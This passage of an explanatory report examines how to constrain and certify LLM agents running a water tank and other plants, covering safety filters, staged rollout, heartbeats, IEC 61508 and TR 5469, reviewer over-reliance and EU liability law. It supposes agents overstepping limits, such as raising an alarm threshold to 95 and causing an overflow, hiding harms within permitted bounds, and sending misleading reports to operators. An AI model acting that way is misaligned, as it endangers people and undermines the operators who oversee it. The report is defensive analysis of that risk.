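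Kagai also calls for limits on the combined effect of several actions. If the tank's agent may raise the target volume by at most 1 cubic metre per request, ten permitted requests would still raise it from 80 to 90 cubic metres. A limit on the target itself prevents this increase, which the per-request limit only slows.

### Trials, staged release and rollback

A trial on a digital twin can stop a bad change before it reaches the plant. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, tested this on a small laboratory machine that moves a continuous sheet of flexible material over rollers. Too much or too little tension can wrinkle or damage the sheet. Agents choose and tune the controller, and each change to it has to pass three checks in simulation before it reaches the machine:

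- The motor commands stay within their limits and don't change too abruptly.
- The new settings perform better than the current ones.
- The controller still works acceptably if the simulation is wrong by a set amount.

The system also prepares to restore the old settings automatically. It reduced tension errors by 56 per cent and speed errors by 82 per cent, outperforming a model-predictive controller on both. At least in this experiment, the checks left the agents enough freedom to improve the machine.

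The test involved one laboratory machine, and the checks were less independent than they look. One agent builds the simulation from operating data, and that simulation is then used to test the changes that other agents propose. The third check allows for errors of a certain size in the simulation's parameters, but it can't detect an effect that the simulation leaves out.

After the trial, software companies usually release a change to a few users first. In Kagai's example, a new payment service gets 2 per cent of the traffic and is observed for 15 minutes, and the system restores the old version if more than 0.1 per cent of transactions fail. A company with 50 identical tanks could similarly try a new pump rule on a few of them first, but the owner of one tank can't apply the rule to only 2 per cent of the water.

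The owner can release the new rule in stages, starting with a lower water level to allow more time to correct its mistakes. If the tank first runs at 60 cubic metres instead of the usual 80, a pump failure leaves 15 minutes before the water reaches the safe limit instead of five. The owner can raise the target once the rule has worked for long enough. Running at the lower level doesn't test how the rule behaves near the limit, so the simulator has to cover those situations.

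In a plant, rolling back the code doesn't restore the earlier water level. Reloading the PLC also stops the pump for 2 minutes, so an automatic rollback when the volume is 87 would push it past the limit, as a cyber-defence agent's restart would. The release system should close the inlet first or wait until the volume is below 86.

The new code should keep the system within the range of conditions from which the old code can recover. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight computers contain a sophisticated main controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the simpler one can handle.

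### When the agent fails

An agent can also stop working. This is more dangerous if the agent sets the pump rate directly than if it only gives the PLC a target. Suppose an agent with direct control sets the pump rate to 1 with the inlet fully open, then crashes when the volume is at 80. The volume rises by 1 cubic metre a minute and reaches the limit in ten minutes, even though all the equipment works.

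The usual remedy is a "heartbeat", a signal that the agent's wrapper sends at regular intervals. If the PLC receives no signal for a minute, it returns to the ordinary pump rule, with the volume still near 81. A heartbeat shows that the program is running but not that it is running well, so the other checks have to continue.

The right fallback depends on the plant. *Cyber-Physical Systems: The Last Defense* (Furrer, 2025) gives the examples of an emergency stop for a train and a reduced top speed for a car whose anti-skid control has failed. Hobbs and colleagues note that a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in a safe circle while somebody deals with the problem. If a plant has no state it can safely hold for a while, its owner can rarely risk using an unproven controller.

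Furrer also warns that protective software adds complexity and brings its own failures and security vulnerabilities. He considers automatic intervention the riskiest stage of runtime protection because it acts directly on the physical world. For example, a false alarm from the tank's filter could cut off the water supply. These risks are a good reason to keep the filter small and to be cautious about using a second language model to supervise the first.

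### Harms within the permitted range

Every method described here enforces conditions that somebody wrote down. An agent can meet all of them and still do damage.

Slow wear is one kind of damage that the barrier filter can miss. An agent could keep the tank between 79 and 81 cubic metres by switching the pump on and off 30 times an hour. The volume would never come near the limit, so the filter would never intervene, but the motor might burn out within months. Engineers can add a rule like the three-second minimum for the hot-water valve, but that limits how quickly the equipment switches, not how often it switches over a year.

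The filter doesn't prevent poor service either. An empty tank satisfies the barrier condition, because 0 is below the limit of 90. A second condition could set a minimum volume, but an unreliable or expensive supply may still not break any rule that a filter can check. The filter also can't detect misleading reports from the agent, and operators may act on them.

Some hazards are missing from the filter because nobody has thought of them. Suppose the agent discovers that it can save electricity by leaving the water almost still for days at a time. The volume stays at 80 and the pump hardly wears, but bacteria may grow in the standing water. If the engineers listed only overflow and running dry as hazards, the filter, the float switch and the digital twin would all fail to detect the problem.

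Hobbs and colleagues therefore say a filter should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. They also suggest recording how long the backup is in control and how large its corrections are. If the tank's filter used to intervene once a month and now intervenes every day, that is a sign that the agent, the pump or the inflow has changed. The standing water would not show up in that record, so someone still has to inspect the plant and check how the agent is running it.

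## Certification, responsibility and law

Before a plant can run with an agent, a filter and a float switch, someone has to accept the evidence that the combination is safe enough. Assessors usually judge this evidence against a functional safety standard such as IEC 61508.

### What the current standards advise

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, lists AI as "not recommended" for software at SIL 2 or above, according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022). The reason is that AI can make it harder to show that software meets its specification, contains no design faults, behaves predictably and is simple enough to understand and test. *AI at work* (2021) notes that the entry concerns AI that corrects faults, and that the entry is neutral at SIL 1.

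In *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university course text, Lundteigen uses "not recommended" to mean that engineers should avoid a technique and have to justify it if they use it anyway. Lundteigen also writes that the edition "does not permit" AI, which is stronger than that definition.

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* reports that the standards for trains, machinery and the process industry give similar advice, and that the nuclear and aviation standards rule out AI at high integrity levels. The car industry's ISO 26262 was an exception in 2022, but only because it didn't mention AI.

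This caution has a good technical reason. Engineers can measure how often a relay fails but not how often new software will, so the standards instead require stricter development methods at higher SILs. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that these methods are not enough for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A team could use every recommended technique and still produce a model that opens the tank's inlet at the wrong moment.

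The required reliability is also far higher than developers usually aim for. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the typical target of 80 to 99 per cent accuracy with a SIL 4 railway function, which may fail about once in 100,000 years. A model that judged the tank once a minute with 99 per cent accuracy would make about 14 mistakes a day. To meet the railway target, it could make only one dangerous mistake in about 50 billion judgements. The comparison is rough, since many mistakes would be harmless and a system could wait for several matching answers before acting, but these two factors would have to make up a very large difference.

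### A classification for AI

ISO/IEC (2024) published a technical report, TR 5469, that sorts uses of AI by how close they are to a safety function. The examples here apply its definitions to the tank:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A model decides when the shut-off valve closes |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | A model checks the valve for wear |
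| B1 | Used only to develop a function that can decide automatically | An agent writes the code that closes the valve |
| B2 | Used only to develop a function that can't decide | An agent writes the code that checks for wear |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An agent sets the tank's target volume |
| D | Outside the safety function, and isolated from it | An agent drafts the maintenance reports |

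The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify, while nobody knows a sufficient set of methods for Class III. According to the report, deep learning models will probably fall into Class II or III. Existing standards are enough for any class at level D, but there is no accepted approach for Class III at any other level. Levels A to C exclude models that keep learning in operation.

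If an assessor put a language model in Class III, it could not be used to write code for the tank's safety PLC, even though the model would never run there. It also could not be used to choose the target volume if its choices affected how often the float switch has to act. The report's example of level C is AI that changes the demand on a safety system. If an agent made the float switch act ten times a year instead of once, overflows would become about ten times as frequent, even though the agent never touched the shut-off.

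Level D is therefore the most practical level for an agent, provided the isolation is real. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) assigns this level to an AI that helps operators understand a gas leak, because a conventional emergency shutdown works independently of the AI. This argument is sound for the shutdown, but it would be weaker if the plant also relied on operators to act before the shutdown, since the AI could mislead them.

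TR 5469 offers only guidance, but its intended successor, TS 22440, will set requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part of TS 22440 covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI that designs, develops or verifies safety functions. The last category would include the coding and testing agents described earlier. The specification is still a draft, and in April 2026 ISO/IEC closed a committee vote on the part that contains examples.

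### The next edition of IEC 61508

The vote on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC (2026) still lists the edition as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition clarifies how AI fits into its scope, but mostly refers engineers to guidance elsewhere.

The draft's three software technology classes resemble those of TR 5469. BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* gives the scope of a 2025 draft, which covers Class I directly and Class II in combination with TS 22440. The scope doesn't list Class III algorithms, although engineers could still assign a SIL to the hardware that runs them. The new edition would therefore be of little use for an LLM agent in Class III. Besides the changes to tool qualification, the edition adds requirements for regression testing, which checks that a change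 hasn't broken something that used to work.

The railway industry is also moving cautiously. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces part of an April 2026 draft amendment to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software. The amendment adds guidance on generative AI but no new technical requirements. It says the standard's table on AI applies to the design of software that runs on the railway, and not directly to tools that write source code. It also says developers who use cloud-based tools should record the model version and consider keeping a local copy. For machine learning inside running software, the draft lists problems that nobody can be confident of solving, including incomplete training data and the difficulty of verifying what a model has learned.

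Under this reading, a railway engineer could use an agent to write code if the code and the tool met the usual requirements. TR 5469's scheme is stricter, with no accepted route for Class III technology even as a development tool. A manufacturer who supplies both railways and water plants may have to justify using the same agent in two ways.

### Three principles of certification

Bucaioni, Cicchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Future Critical CPSs with Trustworthy GenAI Across the Lifecycle*, identify three principles behind the certification of safety-critical systems:

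- **Human responsibility:** it is possible to trace every engineering decision to a responsible person.
- **Independent eyes:** experts who had no part in the design verify and validate the system.
- **Human-first:** developers consider ethical, legal and societal concerns as well as technical qualities.

An agent that designs, tests and operates the tank's software complicates certification, responsibility and law. If it decides to throttle the inlet at 82 cubic metres, the log can record which model chose that number and when, but not a person who chose it. The engineer who started the agent may never have seen the number, and would be responsible only in the sense of having let the agent choose it.

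Independent review is meant to prevent one misunderstanding from passing every check, as happened when the coding, testing and operating agents all relied on the outdated gauge manual. The draft third edition defines three levels of independence for persons, but it isn't obvious how an assessor should apply them to two copies of one model.

Frequent changes are also difficult to assess. Lundteigen describes functional safety assessments as independent reviews that spot-check the main documents, often over a day or two on site. After start-up they might take place every five years. An agent that revised the safety PLC's code every week would make about 260 changes between two such reviews. The plant's ordinary change-approval procedure would have to catch nearly every error, and the people who run it would face the same approval fatigue as other reviewers.

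The human-first principle covers concerns that rarely appear in a specification. An agent told to cut costs might stop supplying one street with water between two and four in the morning, when almost nobody uses it. This could satisfy every limit on volume, pressure and average service while cutting off somebody who runs a dialysis machine at home overnight. An engineer who knew the street might recognise that risk, and so might a good agent, but neither the filter nor the float switch would prevent the shutoff.

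Bucaioni and colleagues conclude that language models should be collaborators within certifiable workflows, not autonomous developers. They would treat each automated step as a potential loss of control unless someone can formally justify its correctness, and they want assurance to continue as the system changes. They start from the premise that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents for safety-critical systems, citing Mitchell and colleagues. They propose a research agenda but report no experiment.

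A defender of autonomous development could accept the principles but reject the conclusion, because a company can make a named person responsible for the decision to let an agent work within stated limits, much as a chief engineer answers for other people's calculations. The limits have to be narrow enough for that person to understand what they are accepting. This is realistic if the agent may only set a target between 75 and 85, but much less so if it may rewrite any control code.

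The independence of a check arguably depends on whether the checker shares the designer's mistakes. For checking a proof, software written by another team may therefore be more independent than a colleague who read the same manual as the designer. Somebody still has to choose what to prove, and that choice also needs independent scrutiny.

Bucaioni and colleagues don't count an automated step as a loss of control if someone can formally justify it. The best defence of autonomy relies on this exception. An agent could change a controller without approval whenever a checker it can't alter proves the relevant properties. This is a reasonable case for autonomy in small, well-specified tasks. It wouldn't cover the sleeping street, where nobody had written down the property to be proved.

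### The competence shadow

Keeping a person in the process helps only if that person still notices what the agent missed. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that reading an AI's safety analysis can narrow the reader's own thinking. Suppose an agent lists overflow, a dry pump and a stuck gauge as the hazards of a water tank. A reviewer could confirm that all three are correct and never think of bacteria in standing water.

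Siddique describes safety competence as a combination of domain knowledge, knowledge of standards, operational experience, understanding of context, and judgement. Language models are strongest on standards and documentation. Four mechanisms then let their gaps affect the human analyst:

1. The AI's list frames what counts as a hazard.
2. Checking the list uses up time that the analyst could have spent looking for other hazards.
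3. Analysts doubt a hazard they found if the AI didn't find it too.
4. Managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule.

The model multiplies these effects. With Siddique's illustrative values, framing leaves 80 per cent of the analyst's ability to find further hazards, checking leaves 30 per cent of that, self-doubt 70 per cent, and the shorter schedule 60 per cent. The product, *s*, is about 0.10. If the AI finds a share *a* of all hazards and the analyst working alone would find a share *h*, the two together find:

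share found = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *h*

Suppose the tank has 100 hazards, and the analyst working alone would find 85 of them. The AI finds 65, and the analyst, reviewing its list, finds only 3 more. Together they find 68, so the plant would have been better off without the AI.

The formula also shows how good the AI would have to be for this way of working to do no harm:

*a* ≥ *h* × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *s* × *h*)

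Siddique gives the threshold for this example as 0.74, but the formula yields about 0.84. The AI has to be nearly as good as the analyst because the analyst adds so little after reading the AI's list.

Siddique compares this arrangement with three others, using the same 85 per cent for an analyst working alone:

| Arrangement | Hazards found (%) |
|---|---|
| AI drafts, analyst reviews | 68 |
| Analyst does the analysis, AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84 |
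| Three analysts and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88 |
| Analyst finishes first, then AI looks for gaps | 90 |

Siddique makes clear that these percentages come from assumed values, not from measurements of safety engineers. Some of the comparisons are also unreliable. With one analyst instead of three, the formula for separate work gives 84 per cent, less than the analyst would find alone. Adding the AI's list can't remove hazards from the analyst's, so the assumed overlap in blind spots is inconsistent with the other figures. The 90 per cent figure assumes that the analyst has as much time as before. If the schedule shrank by 15 per cent and the analyst's ability fell in proportion, the result would be 81 per cent.

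The mechanisms have better support. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Studies of AI-written hazard analyses also found many faults. In one, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. Today's models are much better, and by the formula, an AI that found 90 of the 100 hazards would bring the total found to 91 even if the reviewer's ability fell by nine-tenths. But nobody has the full list of a real plant's hazards, so the owner can't tell whether the AI found 90 per cent of them or 65.

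People who check an agent's hazard analysis should therefore write their own list before opening the agent's, and managers should protect the time this takes. Working in this order adds no expense if the plant was going to pay for a proper human analysis anyway. Siddique suggests that the assessor ask which arrangement the team used for each part of the analysis, whether the AI was good enough for that arrangement, and where each safety claim came from. The assessor can't get these answers from the finished documents, because a table that an engineer thought through can look identical to one that an engineer merely accepted.

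This is also a criticism of tool qualification, which concerns whether a tool's output is right or wrong. A plausible but incomplete list can do harm even if every entry is correct. Siddique proposes qualifying the whole workflow instead. That would be harder to audit, because an assessor can't repeat an engineer's reasoning the way they can rerun a tool.

### Who answers for an agent's decision

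Suppose the tank overflows after an agent, told to stop nuisance alarms, has raised the alarm threshold to 95, and the water injures someone on the walkway. At least three parties could have prevented this:

| Party | What it controls | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Training, updates and published limitations | Warned that the model tends to treat limits as obstacles |
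| Integrator who built the agent | Tools, permissions, filters and tests | Withheld permission to change alarm thresholds |
| Operator of the plant | Instructions, staffing and maintenance | Checked the new threshold and tested the float switch |

The integrator seems the most obvious party to hold responsible here, because a single permission made the accident possible. But if the integrator had locked the threshold and the plant's staff had unlocked it to save time, more of the responsibility would move to the operator. If an unannounced update from the developer had changed how the model interprets instructions, some would move to the developer. Contracts and logs that record permissions, model versions and approvals make it possible to tell these cases apart.

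Some philosophers think there are cases in which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias made the best-known argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), about machines that learn. In outline:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine can't predict or control what it will do well enough.
3. The machine itself can't bear responsibility.
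4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of what it does.

Critics mostly attack the opening premise, arguing that people can be responsible for releasing something they know to be unpredictable. Many legal systems, for example, hold the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for a bite the keeper could not have foreseen. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that our ways of holding one another responsible are varied and flexible enough to cope with such machines.

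The strength of the claim about prediction also depends on the agent's authority. If an agent can only set a target between 75 and 85, an engineer can take responsibility for the worst it could do. The claim is much stronger for an agent that can rewrite the control code, but even then, somebody decided to give it that permission.

The opposite problem may be more common. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest human, who had little control over it. The operator with 12 approval requests in the queue is an obvious candidate, because that operator's name is on the approval even though the queue's designers had far more influence on the outcome. Tracing a decision to a person formally satisfies the human responsibility principle, but it is unfair if that person had 20 seconds and too little information to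 decide.

### The EU's AI Act

Laws answer a narrower question, which is who has to do what before an accident and who has to pay after one. The European Union has the most detailed rules, and several of them take effect soon:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | The new Product Liability Directive, for products that reach the market after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
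| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products under EU product-safety law |

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the AI Act's original dates of August 2026 and August 2027.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) points out that the EU AI Act does not define "agent". The Act regulates "AI systems", which infer from their input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. An LLM agent meets every part of that definition. If an integrator builds an agent on another company's general-purpose model, the developer is responsible for the model and the integrator for the agent, under separate sets of duties. The plant operator that uses the agent has further duties.

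What an agent does therefore matters more than how it works. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it, override it and halt it in a safe state. For the tank, this rules out a stop button that reopens the inlet valve.

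It is less clear whether an agent that only sets the tank's target volume is a safety component. The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which could well apply to the agent. But the explanatory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure and are not necessary for it to function. Its examples include water-pressure monitoring. An agent that runs the pump every day doesn't fit that description. The owner could therefore face stricter rules for an AI that monitors water pressure than for one that controls the pump.

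For critical infrastructure, the Act also lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself. Whether anyone independent checks the system therefore depends on the plant's safety standard, its insurer or its owner.

Agents that only write code fit the Act even less well. Suppose an agent writes a faulty pump rule that could flood the walkway, and an engineer loads it onto the PLC. The program running in the plant is a few lines of ordinary code that infers nothing, so it is probably not an AI system. The agent that wrote it isn't a component of the plant. The high-risk rules may therefore not apply at all. Nannini and colleagues list transparency duties for coding agents, and duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law, if the code goes into products with digital elements.

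An agent that changes in service may need a new assessment. The Act requires one after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. A provider could plan for an agent that varies the target between 75 and 85, but not for every program that an agent might write. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements. They advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's actions, data, connected systems and the people it affects, which is much the same list that an engineer would need for a hazard analysis.

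### Machines, liability and official advice

The Machinery Regulation is stricter about outside checks and requires a third party to assess safety components that ensure a safety function and whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. Machines that evolve in this way or operate with some autonomy must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times.

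"Self-evolving" is an awkward term for LLM agents. Even if its language model stays fixed, an agent may store notes that change what it does the next day, so a manufacturer could plausibly argue that the agent is self-evolving or that it isn't. The requirement for outside assessment wouldn't cover an agent that supervises a machine while an ordinary interlock performs the safety function, which gives manufacturers a good reason to keep the agent and the interlock separate.

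The Product Liability Directive counts software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Courts also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer, and so can an owner who develops a product for their own use.

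The person on the walkway could therefore claim against the company that made the agent without working out why it chose 95. The plant's owner could not use the directive to recover the cost of a burnt-out pump, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. That claim would fall under contract law or other national rules. The directive is also hard to apply when no single product is defective, as when the cost agent and the security agent, each safe alone, together flooded the tank. A court would have to decide whether one agent should have been designed to allow for the other, or whether whoever installed both was at fault.

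In December 2025, government agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on AI in industrial control, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise owners to understand AI's particular risks, check that AI is worth using for the task, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and a safe way to fail. They say language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in such environments.

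The guidance is voluntary. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI but the AI has no permanent connection back into the plant. An agent that studies the tank's records and recommends a new target can work under that arrangement, but one that changes the target directly needs some path into the plant. Its owner would have to justify that path and limit what can pass through it.
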